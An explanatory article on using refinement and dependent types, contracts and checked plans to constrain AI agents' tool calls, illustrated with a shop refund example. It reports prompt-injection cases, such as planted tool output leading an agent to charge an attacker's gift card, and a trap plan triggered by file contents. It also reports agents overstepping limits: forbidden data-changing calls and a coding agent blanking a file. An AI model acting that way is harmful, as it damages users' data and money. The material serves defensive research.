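# Typed specifications of context-dependent safety constraints for AI agents

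## What a typed safety specification is

A typed safety specification describes what a piece of software may receive, return and do, in a notation exact enough for another program to check. Programmers have long used such descriptions to prevent certain mistakes in ordinary code. Language models now act on people's accounts, files and money, and researchers are trying to check them in the same way. This is difficult because, unlike with most ordinary code, whether an action is acceptable often depends on who asked for it and why, and both the request and the rule tend to be in plain language.

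### Agents and tools

Simon Willison's *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function the developer makes available to the model, such as a database search or a command that sends a message. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop. The developer declares which tools exist and what form their inputs take. The model picks a tool and emits a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The developer's code (or, for some tools, the model provider's server) runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either requests another tool or gives its final reply.

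The model therefore never executes anything. Ordinary code sits between its request and the operation, and can inspect the request and refuse it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) calls the instructions and guardrails around the model the "harness", and counts it as one of an agent's four parts, along with the model, the tools and the environment. A typed specification mostly concerns the harness and the tools, because it limits what the model's requests can bring about, regardless of how the model came to make them.

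### Signatures, types and contracts

A function's signature lists the type of each input and the type of the result. A type describes a set of values or programs, and a checker can test whether something belongs to that set. For example, `int` covers the whole numbers and `string` covers text. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, introduces a method `Abs` for absolute values, which takes an `int` and returns an `int`. Using only this signature, a checker can reject a call that passes text instead of a number. This is a static check because it happens before the program runs. But the signature doesn't guarantee that the method returns the absolute value, since a method that returned −7 for every input would have the same signature.

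Predicates close part of that gap. A predicate is a statement about one or more values that is either true or false, such as "y is at least 0". It can serve as a precondition, which must hold before a function runs (`requires` in Dafny), or as a postcondition, which must hold when the function finishes (`ensures`). Together they form a contract in which whoever calls the function must establish the precondition, and whoever writes the function may assume it and must establish the postcondition.

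The guide's example is a method that takes two numbers, x and y, and returns their sum and their difference. Its postcondition is that the sum is larger than x and the difference is smaller than x. Dafny rejects the method because the postcondition fails when y is zero or negative. Once the programmer adds the precondition that y is greater than 0, the proof succeeds, and Dafny also rejects any call for which it cannot prove that y is positive.

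A contract guarantees only what it states. A version of `Abs` that always returns 0 meets the requirement that the result is never negative. *Guardians of the Agents*, a 2025 article by the computer scientist Erik Meijer, describes the same mistake in an agent. A user asks the agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt, and the contract for the task requires that neither file exist afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file satisfies it. Meijer's remedy is to attach a "frame condition" to the deletion tool, a further postcondition requiring that all other files stay unchanged. Strictly, the contract for the task needs one as well, because without it the plan that deletes every text file still satisfies that contract.

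### Statements as types, programs as proofs

Dafny keeps the contract separate from the type, but in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs, the condition can be part of the type itself. Lean's textbook explains the underlying idea, which logicians call propositions as types. A statement p counts as a type whose members are the proofs of p. To prove p, a programmer writes a term t, and the ordinary type checker decides whether t belongs to p. If p is false, the type is empty, so no such term exists. The implication "if p then q" is the type of functions that turn any proof of p into a proof of q, so a programmer proves it by writing such a function that the checker accepts.

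For everyday programming, the useful case is a value paired with a proof about it. Lean's reference manual gives the type `{ n : Nat // n % 2 = 0 }` for the even numbers. Each member consists of a natural number and a proof that the number is even. This is called a subtype in Lean; the more general term for an ordinary type narrowed by a predicate is a refinement type. The proof adds no run-time overhead, since the compiled program stores only the number.

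### From Question to Answer

Meijer (2026), in *In Code They Act, In Proof We Trust*, a talk to software engineers on 30 June, applied this notation to language models. He began with the chatbot of late 2022:

```
llm : Question → Answer
```

`Question` and `Answer` stand for the elaborate structured messages that applications exchange with a model, and Meijer leaves their insides closed. Worry about prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) and about models explaining how to build bombs leads to a stricter version: the model requires a proper question and ensures a safe answer. In Dafny's contract style it looks like this:

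```
method LLM(q: Question) returns (a: Answer)
  requires IsProper(q)
  ensures  IsSafe(a)
```

In Lean's style the same demand becomes a single type:

```
llm : (q : Question) → IsProper q → { a : Answer // IsSafe a }
```

For every question q, given a proof that q is proper, the function returns an answer together with a proof that the answer is safe. Dafny's verifier searches for a proof automatically, whereas in Lean, at least as Meijer presents it, whoever writes the function has to construct the proof, and the function returns it with the answer.

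AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), the published write-up of the talk, points out that both signatures are specifications to satisfy, not evidence that any model satisfies them. Writing down the type is easy, but producing a member of it is hard. Nobody has yet defined the predicates `IsProper` and `IsSafe`, and Meijer holds that nobody can define them for free text. The signature also covers only the final text, so an agent with tools could delete a folder and still return a polite reply. Meijer's answer to this problem is to have the model write its plan as a program, which a checker examines before anything runs.

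Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, measured how far working systems are from meeting contracts of this kind. They examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where the program calls a model and acts on the reply. A proof about an ordinary function's code can guarantee how the function behaves, but a model's reply varies from run to run, and hostile text can steer it. Weng and colleagues conclude that a postcondition on the reply holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

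For each call, one AI agent worked out what the contract should contain without seeing the code, another extracted what the code enforced, and human reviewers checked each step. The program did some checking both before and after 82% of the calls, but only 5.3% of the calls satisfied their whole contract. One system, CodeWhale, ran a model's reply as Python whenever the reply contained a certain kind of code block, without checking whether anyone had approved running it.

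The 5.3% figure depends on which constraints the reconstruction counted as expected, and a more lenient analyst would expect fewer. The runtime tests are harder to dispute. Among the gaps that could lead to harm, Weng and colleagues identified 60 distinct mechanisms and triggered 38 of them. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38. They also rank constraints by what can break them. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions fails whenever the model errs or injected text overrides it. If the program checks the rule, it fails only when the check has a bug, and if the program never offers the model a tool, the model cannot misuse it. Of the constraints that programs placed in the prompt, 67% were only requests to the model.

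### The same action in two contexts

In both of Meijer's signatures, the predicate `IsSafe` takes the answer as its only argument. For many requests, the answer alone is not enough to determine whether it is safe. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur convened in February 2025, records a consensus among the AI safety researchers who attended that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills water in the home of a person who needs assistance. The participants listed a specification language rich enough to express such differences as an open problem. In their view, existing formal methods can express them in some settings but not in others.

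The differences are often sharper with software agents, because a harmless action and a harmful one can match character for character. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database query that is a routine inventory check when one person starts it and unauthorised access when another does. The purpose can also differ when the requester is the same. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), a call to `send_money` is appropriate if the user asked the agent to refund someone who paid them last week, but is theft if the user asked for a summary of an inbox.

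The deciding fact may also be in a record that neither party has in mind. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a test conversation in which a customer returns a tablet worth $989.70 and wants the money on a credit card. The agent offers this and the customer agrees. But the customer had paid by gift card, and the shop's rules allow a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. The same refund would have been correct if the customer had paid with that credit card.

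Siu and colleagues define the context of an action at a given step as the user's prompt, the earlier actions and their results, the agent's memory, the state of outside systems, the sources whose identity the system has confirmed, and a map of which sources may reach which others. They treat security as a relation between an action and a context, so the action alone doesn't determine whether it is secure. In short, context is everything about a request that permission may depend on: who asks, for what, when, with which data and after which earlier actions.

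A predicate that ignores context must give the same verdict in both cases. *Sapien* points out that, for a general-purpose agent, a fixed rule must either permit `send_money`, which allows the theft, or forbid it, which blocks the legitimate refund. Older software mostly avoided this problem. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) observes that such software had limited powers in a limited range of situations, so hand-written permissions and occasional confirmation boxes were imperfect but sufficient.

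### A shop assistant and three rules

Refunds have become a standard test case for agents, and the rules researchers write for these tests resemble those of a real customer-service desk. The retail rules in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, require the agent to confirm the customer's identity, help only one customer per conversation, and obtain an explicit yes before changing an order. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), an online retailer's agent must confirm that a customer is eligible before it moves any money, and must then refund exactly the authorised amount.

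A smaller shop will do for the purpose of explanation. Its assistant reads orders, issues refunds and sends email, with three tools:

```
get_order    : OrderId → Order
issue_refund : Order → Amount → Receipt
send_email   : Address → Text → Receipt
```

These signatures stop the assistant from refunding a piece of text or emailing a number, and they do little else. The shop's owner wants three rules on top of them:

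1. A refund never exceeds the order total.
2. No refund before the return has arrived.
3. No reply that humiliates the customer.

*Soteria* (2026) formally defines an agent in a way that shows where such rules could go. Each tool has a contract, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. The agent as a whole has a set of specifications, which are logical formulas about the trace, the list of all tool calls with their arguments and results. A run conforms if its trace satisfies every formula and every call meets its tool's precondition.

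The limit on the amount can be written into the contract of `issue_refund` as `requires amount <= order.total`. The check compares two numbers that are both available at the time of the call. Even this rule is less precise in English than it looks. Two refunds of 60 euros on an order of 100 euros each pass the check, but together they break the rule as the owner surely meant it.

The rule about returns depends on an event outside the conversation. A precondition could check a field in the order record, or a formula over the trace could require that a lookup showing the parcel's arrival come before the refund. Both rely on a record, so if someone in the warehouse scans the wrong parcel, the check passes and the shop refunds goods it has not received.

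The ban on humiliation can be written as a precondition on `send_email`, with a predicate `Humiliating` that must be false of the text. But the order record has no field that shows whether a text is humiliating, and this can't be calculated. A joke that one regular customer enjoys may hurt another.

Each of these rules raises three questions: can someone state it in the notation, can a program check it, and who decides what its terms mean? For the limit on the amount, the owner only has to decide how to treat repeated refunds. The rule about returns is easy to state once somebody has decided whether "arrived" means that the parcel has reached the depot or that a member of staff has opened it and found the right item inside. A program can then check the rule as far as the records are reliable. Writing the name `Humiliating` into a contract is easy, but someone still has to define it. Whoever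 does so, whether the owner, a lawyer, the customer or a second language model, decides what the assistant may send.

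## How a type can make the permitted action depend on the request

Two of the shop's rules depend on the order total, the size of the refund and whether the parcel has come back, all of which a database can store. When the context is available as data like this, a type can make the permitted action depend on the request. Simple types constrain only which arguments a call takes and what kind of value each one is. Refinement types add a condition on a single value, and dependent function types let the condition on one argument refer to the others.

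### Simple types

The signatures of the shop's three tools use only simple types. For `issue_refund : Order → Amount → Receipt`, the checker only has to compare each argument's type with the type the function expects, so it needs no information about any particular order.

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, describes whole agents in this way. λ_A is a lambda calculus, a very small programming language built from functions. A call to a language model is a function from text to text, a tool is another function, and the agent's loop is a recursion with a limited number of steps. Liu argues that simple types are enough because models and tools exchange text at every point. Liu proved in the Coq proof assistant that a well-typed agent either returns a value of the expected type or stops with a well-defined error. Liu also proved that a loop limited to n steps ends within n rounds, as long as every call to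 a model or tool eventually returns.

Liu derived a checking tool from the calculus. It finds structural faults, such as a loop that the agent has no tool for ending, and it reported at least one error in 94.1% of 835 agent configurations from GitHub. Many projects supply the missing piece in separate Python code, so not all of these agents are broken. Of 50 errors that Liu checked by hand, 23 were false alarms of this sort. The tool checks only how an agent is put together, and a checker of simple types cannot distinguish a refund of 5,000 euros on a 100-euro camera from a correct one.

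Malformed calls are a small part of what goes wrong in practice. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks each proposed tool call against rules written in Lean before the call runs. They tested it with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with retail, airline and telecom tasks. Of the 1,702 calls the system stopped, only 17 had arguments of the wrong form. In another 534, the agent asked for a tool that was not its own, which a list of signatures would also catch. Most of the others were well-formed calls that the situation ruled out, for example because the customer had not confirmed the change or the order belonged to someone else.

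### Refinement types for tool calls

Suppose the owner wants no automatic refund above 50 euros. If amounts are in whole euros, the refund amount has the refinement type `{ a : Nat // a ≤ 50 }`, and the checker must find a proof of `a ≤ 50` wherever the program passes an amount to the refund tool. If the program contains the number 30, the proof is simple arithmetic. If a language model supplies the number while the program is running, no proof can exist in advance, so the program has to test the number and call the tool only in the branch where the test succeeds.

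λ_A has a construct for such tests, `guard`, which compares an agent's output with a predicate while the agent runs. A failed guard is the one way in which a well-typed agent can get stuck. Liu leaves dependent types to future work, and gives as an example the requirement that an output be valid JSON, a common data format. That requirement needs only a predicate on one value, whereas the shop's refund limit needs more.

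Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, uses a refinement type to restrict tool calls. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, and its manifest M lists the kinds of action it may take, such as reading files or sending data over the network. All tool calls go through one function:

```
dispatch_M : { e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ M.caps } → Result
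```

An `Envelope` is a proposed call, and `cap(e)` is the kind of action requested. Metere argues that if this function type-checks, and no other code can reach the outside world, then no call outside the manifest is executed, whatever the model writes.

The released version is in JavaScript, which has no refinement types. Its dispatcher tests each call as it arrives and throws an error if the manifest does not list the action. Either design needs a run-time test, because the model writes its calls while the program is running. The refinement type adds a static check that no programmer has left the test out. Metere warns against repeating at run time a check that the type system has already made, but the type system cannot have checked a call that the model has just written.

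The manifest doesn't change while the skill is loaded, so `dispatch_M` can treat two skills differently but applies the same list to every request made under one skill. The shop needs a limit that changes with each order.

### The refund rule as a dependent function type

Agda is a programming language and proof assistant closely related to Lean. Its notation for a dependent function type is `(x : A) → B`, where the type B can depend on the value x (*Mechanising Denotational Semantics in Agda*, 2026). The usual first example of a dependent type, also used in Fuchs's *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (2025), is a list whose type includes its length. A list of two characters has type `Vec Char 2`, and adding a character gives a list of type `Vec Char 3`.

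Comparisons work the same way. `5 ≤ 6` is a type, and its members are proofs. One rule supplies a proof of 0 ≤ n for every n, and a second rule turns a proof of m ≤ n into a proof of m + 1 ≤ n + 1. Starting from 0 ≤ 1 and applying the second rule five times gives a proof of 5 ≤ 6. A proof of 6 ≤ 5 would have to start from 1 ≤ 0, which neither rule can produce, so the type `6 ≤ 5` is empty.

The refund rule can now go into the signature of the tool. In Lean-like notation:

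```
structure Order where
  id       : Nat
  total    : Nat     -- whole euros
  returned : Bool    -- true once staff have checked the parcel

abbrev Arrived (o : Order) : Prop := o.returned = true

issue_refund : (o : Order) → (a : Nat) →
               Arrived o → a ≤ o.total → Receipt
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, and `Arrived` turns an order into the statement that its return has arrived. The tool takes an order and an amount, as before. It also takes evidence that the return for this order has arrived, and evidence that this amount is at most this order's total.

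Here are two attempts to use it:

```
def camera : Order := { id := 17, total := 100, returned := true }

issue_refund camera 60  rfl (by decide)    -- accepted
issue_refund camera 120 rfl (by decide)    -- rejected
```

The term `rfl` proves that a thing equals itself. To check whether it proves `Arrived camera`, Lean replaces the name with its definition and reads the field in the record, which reduces the statement to `true = true`. The fourth argument, `by decide`, tells Lean to settle a yes-or-no statement by calculation. In the first call the statement is 60 ≤ 100, so the calculation succeeds. In the second call it is 120 ≤ 100, which is an empty type, so nothing the programmer could write in that position would make Lean accept the call. The first call would also fail if the parcel had not arrived, because `rfl` cannot prove `false = true`.

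Of course, nobody writes each customer's order into the program. The order comes from the database and the amount from the model, both at run time, so the program has to test them:

```
def tryRefund (o : Order) (a : Nat) : Option Receipt :=
  if h₁ : Arrived o then
    if h₂ : a ≤ o.total then
      some (issue_refund o a h₁ h₂)
    else none
  else none
```

Each `if` tests a condition and, if it holds, names the proof of it. The function returns either a receipt or nothing. Lean checks this function once, before it runs, for all orders and all amounts. If a programmer deletes the second test, `h₂` no longer exists and the function does not compile. If a programmer tests a different order by mistake, the proof is about that other order, and `issue_refund` does not accept it.

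A type can therefore make the permitted action depend on this kind of context. It permits a 60-euro refund for the camera but forbids one for a 40-euro kettle. To rule out repeated refunds that together exceed the total, the owner can add a field `refunded` for the amount already paid back and require `o.refunded + a ≤ o.total`.

### Access policies as types

Fuchs applies the same idea to access policies in general. Each policy covers a right, the party who wants to exercise it, the object concerned and the environment. Fuchs treats the policy as a type whose members are the permitted combinations of these four elements, and tests this approach on two policies. In the first, a child under 13 may not watch a PG-13 film unless a parent gives permission. In the second, a corporate officer may transfer money from the treasury account only between 9:00 and 17:00 US Eastern time, at most five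 times a day, and from a registered device. The officer must also sign the request with her own key and send it from inside the United States.

Older forms of access control handle both poorly. An access list stores one entry for each person, object and right, so when a child turns 13, somebody has to add an entry for every PG-13 film. Roles reduce the work, because a film can be open to anyone with the role "over 13". But the policy cannot use a date of birth, so another program has to assign the role on the right day, and permission for a single film needs its own role. Systems based on relations, such as Google's Zanzibar, can link a film to its rating and a permission to the parent who gave it. They still cannot use the child's age, and Fuchs finds it hard to make them require that the person who gave permission is that child's parent. The officer's policy is even harder to handle, because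 a separate program would have to move her in and out of the permitted group as the time, her location and the number of transfers changed.

In attribute-based access control, a rule can refer to such facts directly. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a decision point checks attributes of the person, the object and the environment against the rules, then permits or denies the request. In its example, a doctor from the cardiology department may read a highly sensitive medical record while on the hospital's internal network. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this form of control to agents, checking single tool calls and risks that arise across several tools.

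Fuchs compares the typed approach with four existing languages for attribute-based rules: XACML (an industry standard), Cedar (from Amazon), Sentinel (from HashiCorp), and Rego (open source).

| Language | Source of attribute values | Form of the rules | Support for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML | the caller supplies them | fixed structures with conditions on attributes | none yet by proof, though Cedar's method could apply |
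| Cedar | the caller supplies them | fixed structures with conditions on attributes | a proved implementation, which developers then rewrote in Rust |
| Rego | the caller supplies them | logical rules that call one another | mainly tests |
| Sentinel | the policy can fetch them over the web | logical rules that call one another | mainly tests |
| Types in Agda | the program can fetch them, and marks them as assumptions | types and functions | the type checker and any further proofs |

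Fuchs wrote the film policy in Agda and added requirements that the request use a secure connection, arrive before noon and go to an approved server. The function that contacts the server, `safeCall`, accepts only values that come with proofs. A second function, `preCall`, runs the tests and collects the proofs, much as `tryRefund` does. Of two ten-year-olds, only the one whose father has allowed the film receives it. Fuchs also discusses the officer's policy, which is harder than the film policy, but gives no code for it. Its limit of five transfers a day requires a reliable count of earlier transfers.

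The Agda code also shows how easily a policy can end up weaker than its author intended. The type `SafeSender s` certifies the user `s` as a viewer. To construct a proof of it, the program needs a film whose age limit the user meets, or one that a parent has allowed, but the film does not appear in the type. A proof made for a cartoon therefore also works for a PG-13 film. Fuchs's program behaves correctly because `preCall` tests the right film, but another programmer could still call `safeCall` with a proof made for a different film, and Agda would accept it. A dependent type prevents mix-ups only between the things it mentions, so the fix is to add the film to the type and make `safeCall` require a proof about the film it will fetch.

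### The cost of writing policies as types

Fuchs claims that the typed approach is more expressive than existing policy languages. This is true of Cedar and XACML, whose fixed structures leave any further calculation to the caller. The claim is weaker for Rego and Sentinel, which Fuchs places in the same class as the typed approach, and Rego could also express the film policy.

The advantage over Rego is that `safeCall` cannot run without the proofs, whereas a program that calls a Rego engine may ignore its answer. Policy writers can also prove statements about a typed policy itself. Another of Fuchs's examples sorts network protocols into bad, weak and strong groups and uses a proof to ensure that no protocol is in two groups. If someone later puts a protocol in two groups, the program stops compiling. The printed lists put `http` in both the weak and the strong groups, so the program would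 not compile with them.

Agda requires every function to return a value of the right type in finite time, and *Mechanising Denotational Semantics in Agda* lists the checks that enforce this. The restriction is minor for access rules, since a policy should always reach a decision. Rego's designers also limited their language so that it always gives an answer. But the programmer has to satisfy the checks. Fuchs's `User` record contains two functions, one for the permissions that a parent gives and one that tests whether somebody is the user's parent, and both take a `User`. Agda normally rejects such a definition because it can allow a computation that never ends. Fuchs's code switches off the relevant check, so Agda no longer guarantees that false statements cannot be proved. Replacing both functions with plain lists of names and films would have avoided the problem.

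Someone also has to produce the proofs. A Rego engine searches the rules for an answer automatically. In Agda, Fuchs writes a separate routine to test each condition and build its proof. Fuchs calls these routines boring and hopes that a program will eventually generate them. Lean's `decide` already does this for comparisons of numbers, as in the refund example. Conditions that no simple calculation can settle need a more powerful automatic prover or a person to write the proof.

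Sankar and colleagues avoid most of this work by giving up evidence for individual calls. Their rules are ordinary Lean functions that return true or false. They proved once, when building the policy, that the evaluator allows a call exactly when the logical meaning of the rules does, so no call needs a new proof. The retail policy has 17 rules and takes 97 lines of Lean, plus some definitions that it shares with the airline and telecom policies. Their approach lacks the link that `issue_refund` has in its signature. No type requires a programmer to consult the evaluator, so their guarantee assumes that every tool call with consequences passes through it. Their approach seems the better choice for a team that already sends all its tool calls through one component.

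Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes the opposite arrangement for financial agents, in which each action becomes a conjecture and goes ahead only if Lean proves that it meets the firm's rules. To show that this is fast enough for trading, Rashie cites tests of Cedar in which a Lean model took 5 microseconds on average to evaluate a request, compared with 7 for the Rust version. But those tests measured how quickly a Lean program evaluates an access rule, which is close to what Sankar and colleagues do on each call. They are little evidence of how long it would take to construct and check a new proof for every trade.

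### Where the attribute values come from

`Arrived camera` is a statement about a record. If any part of the program can create an `Order`, the assistant's model could supply one with `returned := true` and a total of a million euros. Lean would accept the proofs because they are correct for that record.

Every typed policy depends somewhere on outside facts that the checker cannot verify. In Agda, such a fact enters the program as a postulate, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Fuchs considers it an advantage that postulates are explicit, because reviewers can see which sources the policy uses, but this does not make the sources more reliable.

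Types can at least control which code may create a value. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent may use only bibliography entries that come from the database DBLP. The entries have an abstract type, so the agent's own code cannot build one and has to get it from an approved operation. In the shop, the programmer would hide the constructor of `Order`, so that the model could name an order but only `get_order` could produce one.

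Sankar and colleagues' system follows the same principle without abstract types. Before each decision, it reads the relevant facts from the shop's records and does not accept claims in the model's or a tool's output as evidence. In their example, text planted in a tool's output leads the agent to try to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. The system refuses the charge because it has no record of a confirmation and the card is not on the customer's account.

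Without the check, the five models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, compared with none when it was on, as the design ensures. When the system explained its refusals to the agent, the share of tasks completed went from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. But in retail it fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, so a shop should expect some legitimate requests to fail.

If the facts belong to another organisation, a digital signature can show where they came from. Fuchs sketches a version of the film policy in which a trusted server signs a claim about the viewer's age, and the proof must include both the claim and evidence that the film service trusts that server. The sketch lets any code construct the claim or the evidence for any server and any age. To make the proof useful, the constructors would have to be private to the code that verifies signatures. Even then, the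 claim may be false, because a valid signature proves only who made it.

Some attributes are themselves judgements. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) labels each tool with properties such as its sensitivity and integrity, and writes rules over those labels. A language model assigns the labels and people check them. If a label is wrong, a rule that applies it consistently can still permit the wrong action. Facts that exist only in a customer's message are even harder to handle, because something has to turn the message into a record before any of these rules can apply.

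### Changes between the check and the action

A Lean proof can rely on a record that has gone out of date. Suppose the shop uses the improved rule, `o.refunded + a ≤ o.total`, and two copies of the assistant handle the camera order at the same time. Both read that the shop has refunded nothing, prove that 0 + 60 ≤ 100, and pay 60 euros. The customer receives 120 euros, even though each proof is correct for the record its copy read.

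Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls this stale authorisation. In Peng's example, a team has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10, and two agents each transfer 1 credit from different accounts. Both checks succeed, and the team ends up spending 11 credits. Requiring a person's approval lengthens the gap between the check and the transfer, so the budget may be gone by the time a manager approves. Peng points out that a policy engine that receives the current spending as an input has no control over the data behind it. Peng proposes requiring that every action be permitted by the state of the data immediately before it takes effect. Fuchs also acknowledges the problem and compares it to database transactions, while Metere lists it among the things that the typed dispatcher does not cover.

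In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared different checks across sixteen kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database, with a second program changing the data just before the agent's write. Checking first and then writing led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as not checking at all. When the database tested the condition as part of the write, there were no unsafe writes, and harmless changes did not block the agent. Every one of these trials forced a change between the check and the write. When changes were randomly timed, checking first led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. A small shop might never notice that rate, but an attacker who can time the change could exploit the gap.

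For the camera, a write that includes its own condition looks like this:

```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = refunded + 60
WHERE  id = 17 AND returned AND refunded + 60 <= total
```

If two copies of the assistant send this command at once, the database makes the second wait for the first and then tests the condition again. Because 60 + 60 is more than 100, the second command changes nothing and the shop makes no second payment. The type ensures that no part of the program skips the rule, while the database makes sure the rule still holds when the write happens.

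A common alternative is to give each record a version number and refuse the write if the number has changed. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, this also prevented unsafe writes, but it blocked the agent after 80% of harmless changes, such as a new entry in an audit log. No unsafe write got through when the surrounding program stored the version number it had shown to the model, but 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model had to repeat the number itself. In 43.7% of its proposals, one model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown.

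A condition inside the write protects only what it checks. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions did not cover, and the conditions stopped none of them. Two involved data in other tables, and the version numbers missed those too. In one, the agent deletes a file while another program is adding a reference to it. Including a search for references in the delete command did not help when the two operations overlapped. The search worked only when both programs had to lock the file's record first. A shop that keeps returns and orders in separate tables would need a similar lock.

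For facts that change slowly, an expiry date may be enough. *RTS-ABAC* (2026), a design for access control in electrical substations, keeps a decision valid only until the first of the attribute values it relies on expires. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes further and repeats the required checks at the moment of the action, so that a permission held in a queue or a plan does not take effect if the facts behind it have changed.

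Refunds add another complication because the money moves at a payment provider, and no single database command can cover both the provider's system and the shop's database. Sankar and colleagues handle such cases by recording a reservation before the tool runs. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the reservation stays in place, and the agent cannot issue the refund again until someone finds out.

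## Checking an agent's plan before it acts

The type of `issue_refund` controls a single call, but an agent usually makes several, and they can be harmful in combination. Reading an order and sending an email are each harmless, but emailing one customer's order to another customer is not. Meijer proposes that the model write out its whole plan before any tool runs, which lets a checker catch such combinations.

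### Effects in the signature

An effect is anything a program does beyond returning a value, such as deleting a file or sending a message. The signature `Question → Answer` has no place for effects. In June 2023 OpenAI added tool calls to its models, and AI Engineer's write-up of Meijer's talk describes how this changes the type:

```
llm : Question → IO Answer
```

In Lean, `IO` marks a computation that may have effects on the way to its result. It does not specify which effects. A computation that reads the clock and one that empties a bank account both have the type `IO Answer`, provided each ends with an answer. Requiring a safe answer makes little difference:

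```
llm : Question → IO { a : Answer // IsSafe a }
```

The program has to run the computation, including its side effects, to get the answer and its proof, so it can still do damage before it returns a safe reply. While Meijer was preparing the talk, Claude Code, a coding agent, ran a Perl command that blanked one of his source files, `LlvmBackend.kt`.

Meijer's first repair moves `IO` to the right, inside the braces:

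```
llm : Question → { plan : IO Answer // IsSafe plan }
```

The condition now applies to the computation, and the model supplies both the computation and the proof before a separate component runs the computation. This leaves time for a check, but the checker can see almost nothing of what the computation would do. A program can run a value of type `IO Answer` or combine it with another, but it cannot inspect the value to list the files it would delete. According to the write-up, this limit applies to inspecting plans in this form, and there may be other ways to reason about `IO` in Lean.

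### Plans as data

Meijer's second repair replaces the computation with a description of it. The model returns a data structure that sets out the operations, and a separate program, the interpreter, carries them out later. The write-up illustrates this with a small language for plans that handle files. In shortened form:

```
inductive Plan where
  | done   : String → Plan
  | read   : String → (String → Plan) → Plan
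  | remove : String → Plan → Plan
```

A plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or remove a file and continue. A `read` step holds the file's path and a function that takes the file's contents and returns the rest of the plan. A `Plan`, even one that starts with `remove`, has no effect on any file until the interpreter runs it.

The safety policy is a predicate on plans, and two rules define it:

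```
inductive NoDeletion : Plan → Prop where
  | done : ∀ (text : String), NoDeletion (.done text)
  | read : ∀ (path : String) (next : String → Plan),
           (∀ contents, NoDeletion (next contents)) →
           NoDeletion (.read path next)
```

Under the `done` rule, a plan that only returns an answer deletes nothing. Under the `read` rule, a plan that starts by reading a file deletes nothing if the rest of the plan deletes nothing, whatever the file contains. `remove` has no rule, so there is no proof that a plan deletes nothing if it could reach a `remove` step.

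Suppose the user wants to know how many characters `LlvmBackend.kt` contains. The model can return this plan and proof:

```
def countChars : Plan :=
  .read "LlvmBackend.kt" fun contents =>
    .done (toString contents.length)

theorem countChars_ok : NoDeletion countChars :=
  NoDeletion.read _ _ (fun _ => NoDeletion.done _)
```

The proof has the same shape as the plan. It applies the `read` rule once and then, for arbitrary contents, the `done` rule.

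The words "for arbitrary contents" matter because nobody has read the file when the checker examines the plan, and a plan may do different things depending on what it finds:

```
def trap : Plan :=
  .read "notes.txt" fun contents =>
    if contents = "tidy up"
    then .remove "LlvmBackend.kt" (.done "Finished")
    else .done "Nothing to do"
```

With almost any file, this plan deletes nothing, so a test on a thousand sample files would probably miss the problem. But `NoDeletion` requires a proof for every string the file could contain, and there is no proof for "tidy up" because the rest of the plan then starts with `remove`. An attacker who could write to `notes.txt` could trigger the deletion with that one string.

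The interpreter accepts only plans that come with a proof:

```
run : { p : Plan // NoDeletion p } → IO String
```

The effects are now in `run`, which the developer wrote, and the model produces only data.

The guarantee does not limit which files a plan may read, and it does not protect files if the interpreter deletes one while carrying out a `read`. It also depends on what counts as deletion. The Perl command that destroyed Meijer's work emptied the file without removing it. `Plan` cannot express that command because it has no operation for writing. But if a developer added a `write` operation and a rule permitting it, a plan could use it to empty a file and still have a valid proof of `NoDeletion`.

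For the shop, the operations would be the assistant's three tools. In the earlier refund example, a programmer wrote `tryRefund` by hand, but here the model would write a similar plan for each request. One such plan would look up order 17, refund 60 euros if the parcel has arrived and the amount fits, and otherwise email the customer. The proof would have to show that, for every possible order record, the plan issues the refund only after both tests succeed.

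### Proof-carrying code

Meijer takes this design from proof-carrying code, which clauz3's *Background And Related Work* traces to a 1996 paper by Necula and Lee on operating-system kernel extensions and to Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). An untrusted producer sends a program with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. The recipient runs a small checker on the proof, so it does not have to trust the producer. An agent's policy covers emails, payments and files rather than the memory and type safety that the original policies covered.

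clauz3 is a tool that checks Python programs written by agents, and it changes the scheme in two ways. The agent sends no proof, so clauz3 looks for one itself with Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas. The agent also proposes the contract, for example that the program emails only Bob and does so at most once. The user then approves the contract without having to read the code. An agent may ask for a weak contract, but it has to do so openly, since even a program with no limits on email must declare that it has none.

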